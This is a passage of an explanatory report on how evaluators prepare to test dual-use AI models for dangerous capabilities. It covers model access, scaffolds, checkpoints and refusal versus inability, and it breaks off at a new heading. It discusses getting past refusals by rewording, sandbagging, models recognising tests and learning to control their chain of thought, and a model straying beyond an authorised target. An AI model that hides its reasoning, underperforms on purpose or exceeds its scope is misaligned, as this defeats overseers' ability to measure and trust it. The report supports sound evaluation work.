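# What an Evaluator Needs Before Testing a Dual-Use AI Model: the Object of Evaluation, Model Access and Staff

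## What dual-use models are and what has to be settled before testing

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are useful both for ordinary work and for causing serious harm. A model that helps a biologist fix a failed experiment may also help someone else grow a pathogen, and one that finds software flaws for the software's owner can find them for an intruder. Developers, government institutes and outside specialists therefore test such models for dangerous abilities, and the results inform decisions about what protections to add and whether to release the model. What a test can show depends heavily on arrangements made beforehand: which version of the model the evaluators get, what they may do with it, what they know and how long they have.

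### The definition and its legal standing

The term entered US policy through the White House's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such risks include substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;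 and evading human control through deception.

Much of an evaluator's preparation follows from this wording. A model counts if someone could easily modify it to be dangerous, so testing it only as sold can miss dangers that a modified version would pose. A model still counts even if its developer ships it with protections against misuse. The clause about protections also appears in the glossary of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, kept it too.

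President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). NIST's guidance, AI 800-1, which was always voluntary, seems not to have got past its second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March 2025, and a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed the guidance as in consultation at the end of that year. In 2026 NIST sought comments on a different draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

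In US policy, the nearest successor to this definition is narrower. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created the category "covered frontier model", which depends on a model's cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order did not define the category and gave agencies until 1 August to do so. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside it.

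The older definition was never easy to apply. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on NIST's first draft of 2024, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that at least 180 public models already met the conditions on size and training, or about 120 if narrow models, such as those of biological sequences, were excluded. They found it unclear what "high levels of performance" at a dangerous task meant, and thought few if any of those models posed serious risks at the time. They added that biological design tools, which are specialised models with clear potential for misuse, might not qualify as foundation models at all. They suggested naming some clear inclusions, such as any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and otherwise leaving the definition somewhat ambiguous, since nobody knew which models were dangerous.

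Whether a model is dual-use depends on how well it does dangerous things, which someone has to test. Better drafting of the definition would not remove this circularity. NIST's approach is to look first at "proxy models", which are deployed models of similar ability, and use them to forecast what a new model might do.

### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models and know most about how they built them. Governments have also set up institutes to test models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and, inside NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, CAISI's recent work includes evaluations of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint exercise with the British institute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit models to CAISI, but it then took the announcement down,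 as Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported. By October ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* was calling NIST's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body under a new name.

Outside government, a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Non-profits do much of the work, including METR, which tests models before and after release, and SecureBio, which concentrates on biology. Contractors are newer to the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Outside evaluators mostly get whatever access the developer agrees to give, except with open-weight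 models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and alter.

### Words for the model and for access to it

A model's weights are the parameters in the definition above. They are billions of numbers, set by training, that determine which output follows from an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell use of the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, adjusting its weights to suit a task or change some behaviour. A scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps.

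Safeguards are measures against misuse, and how they can be bypassed depends on where they are. Some are in the model's weights, as when a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken these trained refusals. Others are outside the weights, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen inputs and outputs and block the dangerous ones. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on a private machine without the classifiers.

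With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but cannot see the model's internal computation. Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) or the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers all internal states and the gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would change the output, and lets the evaluator retrain the model freely. Casper and colleagues (2024) classed fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues (2026) put part of it under grey-box. This report follows Charnock and colleagues because someone who fine-tunes through an API never sees the weights.

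### Apollo's prerequisites

In 2024, Apollo Research, a start-up that tests models for deception, responded to NIST's request for advice on its duties under the 2023 order. Apollo listed prerequisites for an evaluation and argued that without them it would be impossible or much less useful.

The parties have to agree on the object of evaluation. Apollo wanted the object to be the whole AI system, including the affordances (tools and other opportunities to act) that someone could realistically give it.

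Evaluators also need access and other resources, and how much they need depends on the question. Apollo considered ordinary querying enough for exploratory work and some behavioural tests. It wanted fine-tuning access to find out how close a model is to a capability it does not yet show, and a version without guardrails to distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that declines to do it.

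Finally, the team needs both technical staff and experts in the subject being tested, such as biological weapons. Without technical staff, experiments run with the wrong settings or never run. Evaluators who lack subject experts may choose the wrong experiment or misread the results of a sound one.

Having more of one of these does not make up for having too little of another. A virologist with only a public account will mostly get refusals, while an engineer who has the full weights but doesn't know biology will get fluent protocols that they can't grade.

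### Why the threat model comes first

None of this can be specified in the abstract, so Apollo's procedure starts with a threat model, which states how the behaviour in question could lead to harm. Evaluators who skip it risk measuring the wrong property. Apollo recommends getting outside criticism of the threat model, ideally peer review, before building any tests. NIST calls its version a threat profile and asks for the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. It wants developers to write these profiles before training begins. One capability can appear in several profiles because different actors would use it differently, as a criminal gang and a state would with automated discovery of software vulnerabilities.

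The same model can pass an evaluation designed around one actor and fail an evaluation designed around another. Suppose the actor is a lone individual with little training who wants to obtain a known pathogen, which is close to one of NIST's illustrative cases. This person has an ordinary account, so evaluators should test the product with its safeguards on. They should concentrate on the steps at which novices fail, and compare the results with what the same person could do using existing tools, because NIST counts only the risk that a model adds. Now suppose the actor is a state laboratory that already employs scientists and might steal the weights. Help with beginners' mistakes would be of little use to it, and the developer's classifiers would offer no protection once the weights were stolen. The evaluators therefore need a model without refusals and experts who would recognise a real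 advance.

The threat model also helps evaluators judge how much a result matters. NIST points out that harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Materials, equipment and distribution can remain the main obstacles.

However, a list drawn up in advance directs attention away from threats that are not on it. NIST's partial remedy is to let experts experiment freely with intermediate versions of the model, looking for misuse that nobody predicted, and to keep adding to the list. That seems right, though open-ended exploration can only give grounds for adding threats, not for removing them.

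### Four claims that need different evidence

An evaluation may try to show that a capability exists, how often a behaviour occurs, that a capability is absent, or that safeguards hold.

The easiest claim to establish is that a capability exists. Apollo uses "red-teaming" for an active search that aims to demonstrate a capability, without claiming how often it would appear in normal use. One real success is enough, such as a working exploit for a flaw that nobody had described before, however many other attempts fail. The evaluator still has to rule out luck and memory, so NIST recommends keeping test material out of the training data and measuring any overlap. Success also proves only the ability tested, and NIST warns that cheap benchmarks can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

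Evaluators need a sample of inputs to claim how often a behaviour occurs. Apollo uses the term benchmarking for estimating how likely a behaviour is over a certain range of inputs. The wording of a prompt can have a surprising effect on results, so Apollo advises averaging over several phrasings and repeating runs. The test conditions can also produce the behaviour. In its study of deception, Apollo gave the model a scratchpad for its reasoning. It worried that this might prompt the model to play a deceptive character, so it ran the experiment again to measure the scratchpad's effect. A newer and harder problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in contexts where they believe no one is watching.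 If a model recognises a test, the rate measured there may be a poor guide to the rate in use.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder, because the claim covers every prompt, tool, number of attempts and round of further training that a realistic attacker could use. A failed search is some evidence of absence, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to find the capability if it existed. The maxim Apollo repeats, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore too strong if taken literally. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and the test never gives a false alarm but misses a real capability half the time. A negative result lowers the probability only to 33%. With a miss rate of 5%, it would fall to just under 5%. Evaluators seldom know their miss rate, but good access, enough time and the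 right staff all reduce it.

Repeated failures do not rule out a low success rate that could still matter. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can exclude, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a success rate of 1% has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% bound also applies only to the prompts and scaffold tested, so a better scaffold needs a new test.

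NIST describes an approach that takes fewer resources, which is to test the model on a task that experts are confident is much easier than the misuse itself. If the model fails after a serious effort to draw out its best performance, it probably cannot carry out the misuse. This inference works well for weak models but no longer applies once a model passes the easier test. In the longer term, Apollo hopes evaluations will examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

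The claim that safeguards hold is also a claim of absence, in this case of successful attacks, and it applies to the protected product instead of the underlying model. A single bypass refutes it for that version. NIST describes current safeguards as often brittle, since rewording a request may be enough to get past a trained refusal. It advises giving the attacking team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and making up for any shortage of time or expertise with extra access or an easier task. The result also becomes less reliable over time, because people keep publishing new ways around safeguards after the test ends.

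False negatives, where a test fails to detect a dangerous capability, are the main worry because they are less likely to be corrected than false alarms. After a false alarm, a developer may add unnecessary protections or delay a useful product, but further testing can correct the mistake. After a false negative, the developer may release the model without protections, and no one has a reason to look again until somebody misuses it. If the release includes the weights, the developer can do little to take them back. Many ordinary shortcomings in testing make false negatives more likely, such as scoring a refusal as inability, using a crude scaffold or allowing too few attempts. So does sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test.

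Under NIST's recommended order of work, evaluators may begin with automated tests that need few resources. They can stop if the results indicate that the model lacks the capability, and move to more resource-intensive tests if the results are unclear or worrying. This sequence is safe only if the early tests are more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a capability. To allow for the remaining error, NIST suggests a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the developer expects in the real world. It suggests a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

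## Specifying exactly what is being tested

A test result describes one combination of model, software and settings. If a report gives only the model's trade name, readers cannot tell whether the result applies to the product on sale, a stolen copy of the model, or an earlier version used only within the developer. The evaluator and the developer therefore have to agree on what the object of evaluation includes besides the model itself, and record the details.

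### Models, systems and affordances

Apollo Research wants the object of evaluation to be the whole AI system. It counts as affordances both the model's tools and the number and variety of people with access to the model, because wider access makes misuse more likely. It also includes affordances the model does not have yet, because users can adapt a general-purpose model to jobs its developer never planned, and an evaluation built around one intended use would soon be out of date.

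*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) laid the groundwork for this view at Apollo. It distinguishes an AI model, which consists of an architecture and weights, from an AI system, which also includes the prompts and databases around the model. In one of its examples, a model has no skill in attacking computers, but its system prompt (standing text that the software places before each user's message) contains the documentation for an offensive hacking tool. The model can read and apply the documentation, so the system has a dangerous ability that the model alone lacks.

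Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish three senses in which a system can do something. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities include whatever it could do after obtaining further affordances by its own actions. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, which makes the sum reachable. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat even though nobody can talk to it.

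An evaluator observes only what a system does with a particular set of affordances. Placing the system in an environment where it can look for tools gives evidence about its reachable capabilities. No test can directly measure absolute capabilities, because nobody can supply every hypothetical tool. Apollo's formula avoids this problem by including only affordances that someone could "realistically" provide, but it leaves "realistically" undefined, so evaluators have to use the threat model to decide which affordances qualify.

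The distinction between a system and its affordances is also unclear. Sharkey and colleagues classify scaffolding as both. Apollo's comment to NIST lists post-training enhancements among the affordances, although further training changes the weights and therefore, in Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the system itself. How an item is classified matters little as long as the specification includes it.

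### The case for testing only the product

The narrower choice is to test the product as the developer ships it, which is the only version most users encounter. NIST points out that misuse risk depends not only on the model but also on the attacker's resources and limits, how developers build the model into applications, and society's defences. A result for an unprotected model with generous tools may overstate the danger from a product whose customers can't get the unprotected model or those tools. The shipped product is also well defined, so a second team can repeat the test, whereas the list of things someone might add to it is open-ended. And since the safeguards are part of the product, a test that removes them can't show whether they work.

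However, the developer may soon update the product, customers connect their own tools to it through the API, and someone who steals the weights doesn't need the product. A product test is informative about attackers who use the product as the developer sells it.

That suits the lone novice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests making such tests realistic by taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. Apollo's broader object of evaluation is a better fit for a state laboratory with stolen weights, because it includes the tools, software and further training that the laboratory could add. A criminal group that rents the model through an API and writes its own scaffold falls in between, because it has to get past the developer's classifiers but chooses its own tools.

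Accepting more than one object of evaluation resolves most of the dispute over what to test. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a downstream application. Each of these is a separate object and needs its own specification and result.

### What enhancements after training can add

Affordances matter to the extent that they improve a model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques of five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, selection among several candidate solutions, and data generation. Because the techniques improved performance on different tasks, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute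 to get the same improvement.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments, and the systems they surveyed are now old, so their multiples aren't a reliable guide to current models. Their other main point, that many different actors can enhance a model, still holds, so a developer doesn't fully control what its model will be able to do after release.

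In a more recent example, a model's score rose without further training. ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's own scaffold. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

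OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it arguably removed a handicap here, since it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. Whether it inflated the score or removed a handicap matters little to a safety evaluator, because a generic scaffold had lowered the score by nearly two-thirds and OpenAI offers both settings to its API customers.

### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

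OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar effect at a higher level in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores, published on the same day, for two scaffolds. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

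| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold shifts the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort strongly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly affects them in the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who had tried only one scaffold would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about effort. More effort also doesn't reliably raise scores, since the model did much better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

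The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On the games that both set-ups solved at a given effort level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid, but for different purposes. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model does with the features its developer built for it. Mixing the two produces false comparisons. The news site TNW found that Astra's 99.9% had circulated widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

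ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the same gap in a test of hacking skill could reverse a decision. Suppose a developer had promised stronger protections for any model that scored above 80% on that test. Astra would have needed them under one scaffold but not the other. The higher score matters for misuse, because an attacker with API access has no reason to choose the weaker scaffold.

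### Two checkpoints with one name

The first line of a specification should identify the checkpoint, a saved version of a model from one point in its training. A product name is not enough, because a developer may use it for several checkpoints. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from the version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April 2026, which Epoch AI judges to be much stronger. Some people who judged Mythos no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were using scores from the early version, for which that judgement was about right.

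The UK AI Security Institute tested both versions on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. It never finished a second exercise, Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute concluded in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading models can do.

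The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence for that conclusion on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally able, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20. In 62,120 of those, the successes are split between the two groups of ten at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. Equally able checkpoints would therefore show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, which is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. An evaluator would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

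Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI reports that no other model finished Cooling Tower in ten attempts. If that count includes the early checkpoint, an exact test combining the two exercises gives a p-value of about 0.07. The April version also scores much higher on Epoch AI's index, which draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, the institute's first published figures were for a different checkpoint from the one that Anthropic's partners received. An evaluator who gets a model before release should therefore ask whether training has finished. The specification should record an exact identifier, such as a cryptographic hash of the weights file, which changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator with only API access can't compute the hash and has to rely on the developer's written assurance.

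### The remaining items

The specification should include the full system prompt, since a summary could leave out a sentence that changes the model's behaviour. If the system has a retrieval database (a store of documents from which the software adds text to the prompt), the specification should also give the database's contents and date.

Describing safeguards as "on" or "off" is too imprecise. "Off" could mean that the developer disabled the classifiers, that the evaluators found prompts that got past the refusals, or that they used a helpful-only model, which was trained without refusals. Comparisons need the same precision for each model. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models stray beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond the target 48% of the time, and Astra 0% of the time.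 OpenAI uses that phrase only for Sol. If Astra ran with safeguards, the difference would partly measure their effect.

The list of tools should include what each one lets the model do, such as run code, save files or reach the internet. Tools can change what a score measures. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. The model wrote planners and game simulators, and for one maze game it built separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize advises treating those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

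The scaffold entry needs to give the software version and describe how the scaffold handles memory, because differences in memory handling separated Astra's two sets of scores. A simple scaffold can still be the right choice. The UK AI Security Institute uses one with a fixed token limit for its trend estimates to keep results comparable over the years, and it states that this understates what models can do. The estimates are therefore useful for measuring the pace of change, but they can't show that a model lacks a capability.

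Reasoning effort and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are, are quick to record. NIST asks developers to document prompts and these settings in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the evaluation. The UK institute uses separate practice tasks to find the settings that give the strongest performance. Tuning the settings on the test tasks could make a model look more capable than it is.

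A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. Evaluators write pass@1 for the success rate on a single attempt and pass@8 for the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Epoch AI's survey found that cyber benchmarks differ widely on this. The UK institute's tests use pass@1, one of Anthropic's uses pass@8, and OpenAI uses pass@12 for one set of tasks and pass@16 for another. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% on pass@1, 57% on pass@8, 72% on pass@12 and 81% on pass@16. The most relevant figure depends on how easily an attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when an exploit works, so many attempts are realistic, but someone following a laboratory protocol may learn only after weeks of work that a step was wrong.

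The last item is who has access and through which channels. NIST's list of channels includes public release of the weights, an API, and altered versions from other companies. Access determines which attackers the evaluator has to consider. Anthropic limited the April version of Mythos Preview to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Releasing the same weights to the public would not have changed the benchmark scores, but it would have changed the object of evaluation under Apollo's definition.

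### Open-weight and biological models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many items in the specification no longer have a single value. Users choose the system prompt, tools, scaffold and sampling settings, and they can leave out the classifiers. They can also retrain the model, for ordinary or harmful purposes, and share the altered copies. The object of evaluation is then the released weights and the modified versions that people could realistically make from them. Sharkey and colleagues regard open release as a sudden jump in affordances and would allow it only after an audit had shown that the risks were small enough.

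Modified copies of a model can appear quickly. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) describe an academic group that built a general model of genomes and, as a precaution, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. The model was open, and within a few weeks other scientists had fine-tuned it on such viruses. Pannu and colleagues concluded that the precaution had done little to reduce risk. Testing only the original model would not have shown that anyone with suitable data could fill the gap, though how dangerous the altered model was is a separate question.

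Some specialised biological models take in a genetic or protein sequence and return another sequence or a predicted structure. They don't converse, so they can't decline a request, and the safeguards line of the specification may read "none" or list only what the developer kept out of the training data. Evaluators of such a model won't mistake a refusal for inability, but they do have to state how many candidate sequences the model generated and how they chose among them, because selection can improve the result.

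A novice might get little from using a protein or molecular design tool directly, but Pannu and colleagues note that chatbots can now operate these tools for their users, and that both kinds of model can connect to automated laboratories. When they wrote, no published study had assessed these combinations. If the threat model includes a novice, evaluators should test the language model and the design tool together, because separate tests could clear each of them and still miss what they can do jointly.

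### A filled-in specification

Suppose a developer plans to release Larch 2, a fictional general-purpose model, through an API. The threat model is a criminal group that wants to break into the networks of small companies. The evaluators need two objects of evaluation because they want to know both whether the safeguards would stop the group and what the group could do if the safeguards failed.

| Item | Product test | Capability test |
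|---|---|---|
| Claim at issue | The safeguards stop customers from getting help with an attack | The model cannot complete an attack on a small company's network |
| Checkpoint | Release build of 14 September, with hash | Helpful-only build of 14 September, with its own hash |
| System prompt | Default API prompt, full text attached | Evaluators' prompt, full text attached |
| Retrieval database | None | Public manuals for security tools, list attached |
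| Safeguards | Trained refusals, plus input and output classifiers at release settings | No refusal training, classifiers disabled |
| Tools | Web search and code execution, as sold | Command line and common security tools inside a sealed test network |
| Scaffold | Attackers' own software, version attached, connected through the API | The same software, with reasoning retained and compaction on |
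| Reasoning effort | Every level on sale | The best level on practice tasks |
| Sampling | Any setting the API permits | Temperature 1.0, chosen on practice tasks |
| Attempts | 200 harmful requests, up to 50 rewordings of each | 20 runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens each |
| Users with access | Any business with a verified payment card | Stands for anyone who defeats the safeguards |

The specified number of attempts limits what the evaluators can conclude. If all 20 runs of the capability test failed, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 14% per run, at 95% confidence.

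### When an old result lapses

A test result is no longer valid once any part of the specification changes in a way that could plausibly alter it. Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before any decision that expands a system's affordances, including each new stage of a gradual release. The UK institute's more concrete list of occasions for testing includes significant model updates, new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the launch of a fine-tuning service. It also includes outside events, such as a new agent framework or a newly discovered way around safeguards.

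For Larch 2, a new checkpoint would invalidate both tests. A stricter classifier would affect only the product test, which the evaluators should then repeat, since even a change meant to strengthen safeguards can open a gap in them. A fine-tuning service would call both tests into question, because customers could use it to weaken refusals or teach the model missing skills. A better public scaffold could overturn a reassuring capability result even if the developer changed nothing. If someone stole the weights, the product test results would still be accurate for the product, but they would not show what the thief could do with the model.

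A positive result stays valid longer than a negative one. If Larch 2 completes the attack with today's scaffold, better tools will not remove that ability, so the finding holds until the developer changes the weights. Even then, someone may still have the old weights. If Larch 2 fails, each new tool or improved technique is a reason to test it again.

Developers change prompts and tools too often for evaluators to repeat every test each time. Evaluators can instead rerun a small fixed set of tasks after each change, and the full evaluation if the scores move. The Mythos figures show the risk of making that set too small, since ten runs cannot reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. Evaluators can get more information from the same runs by counting the steps the model completes, because after a change the model may get much further through an attack without yet finishing one.

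## What can be concluded from querying a model

Most outside evaluators work with black-box access. A chatbot subscriber has it, and so does a government institute that can query an unreleased model with its protections switched off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes forms of black-box access that can be ranked, with the public product at the bottom. Each step up removes one way of misreading a failed test. Developers don't have to grant these forms of access in order, so an evaluator may see a model's reasoning without getting a version that doesn't refuse.

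### The public product and the pre-release API

An evaluator who has only the public product can't always tell which model produced an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it rerouted most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anyone who tested Opus 5.5's hacking skill through an ordinary account may have measured Opus 4.8 instead. The score would be accurate for the product customers get but almost no evidence about Opus 5.5.

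The product can also rule out some methods of testing. Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so outside evaluators can't compare its performance with and without reasoning. New API accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic added this restriction to make the model harder to copy, but it also prevents evaluators from rewriting the history to test whether the model would continue a task it would have refused to begin.

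Rate limits may keep evaluators from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result (Charnock et al.). If an account allows five long agent runs a day, 300 runs take two months. A pre-release API with higher limits helps evaluators tell whether a behaviour is absent or just rare, and lets them report a danger while the developer can still change the release.

### Refusal or inability

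When the developer's classifiers are running, an evaluator can mistake a blocked answer for a failed one. Switching the classifiers off shows whether they or the model stopped the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards the company applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. The product's resistance to malicious requests therefore seems to depend heavily on those safeguards. An evaluator who had tested only the product could easily have attributed that resistance to the model's training.

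Anthropic also sells some models under two names. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, but says Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable scored lower than Mythos on a biology test, the gap would measure the effect of the safeguards.

A model's trained refusals remain after the classifiers are turned off, but a helpful-only model lacks most of them. Suppose a released model completes a dangerous task in 5% of runs and refuses in 90%. It therefore succeeds in half of the runs in which it attempts the task. If it refuses easy and hard versions of the task equally often, an attacker who got past the refusals could expect to succeed about 50% of the time, ten times the measured rate.

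Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that refused to take part would have scored near zero regardless of its skill, so the comparison would not have shown which model was more capable.

A helpful-only model is still an imperfect stand-in for the released model, because it is a separate checkpoint and its skills may differ. It may also refuse some requests. Anthropic, for example, describes its variant as having "reduced safety training". Evaluators should count the remaining refusals and report them separately from failures.

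Without a helpful-only model, evaluators have to find prompts that get past the model's refusals, a technique UK AISI lists among its methods for exploring what a model can do. This takes time they could have spent testing the capability. The prompts may also distort the model's answers, so a failure with these prompts is weaker evidence of inability than a failure by a helpful-only model.

### Checkpoints, model sizes and the chain of thought

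Access to several checkpoints helps evaluators distinguish an ability the model never had from one that later training removed or hid. If an intermediate checkpoint designs a working exploit and the final one doesn't, evaluators have a reason to investigate the final stages of training before reporting that the model lacks the ability.

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the stronger one. But according to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research and development (R&D) than the model Anthropic released. METR's result could therefore overstate what the released model can do, although it remains relevant to anyone with access to the earlier version, including Anthropic's staff.

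Smaller models from the same family can show whether an ability is approaching, especially if evaluators score partial progress. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it completes each step 50% of the time, it finishes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it finishes 11% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60%. An evaluator who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, even though the success rate per step rose steadily.

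The raw chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Many products hide it or show only a summary. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit in the model's ability. For example, a model might write a laboratory protocol with a wrong concentration because it made an arithmetic error, or because it deliberately gave a harmless answer without disclosing this. The reasoning might differ between these cases even if the protocol is identical.

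If a model's chain of thought contains a plan to give a wrong answer, that is good evidence of sandbagging, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence against it. In April 2026 METR reported that a little fine-tuning raised four models' average ability to control their chain of thought on request from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks. Both figures are low, which is reassuring for now, but the ability was easy to increase. Evaluators should also ask whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, because that gives a model an incentive to stop writing it down.

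### What a series of failures can establish

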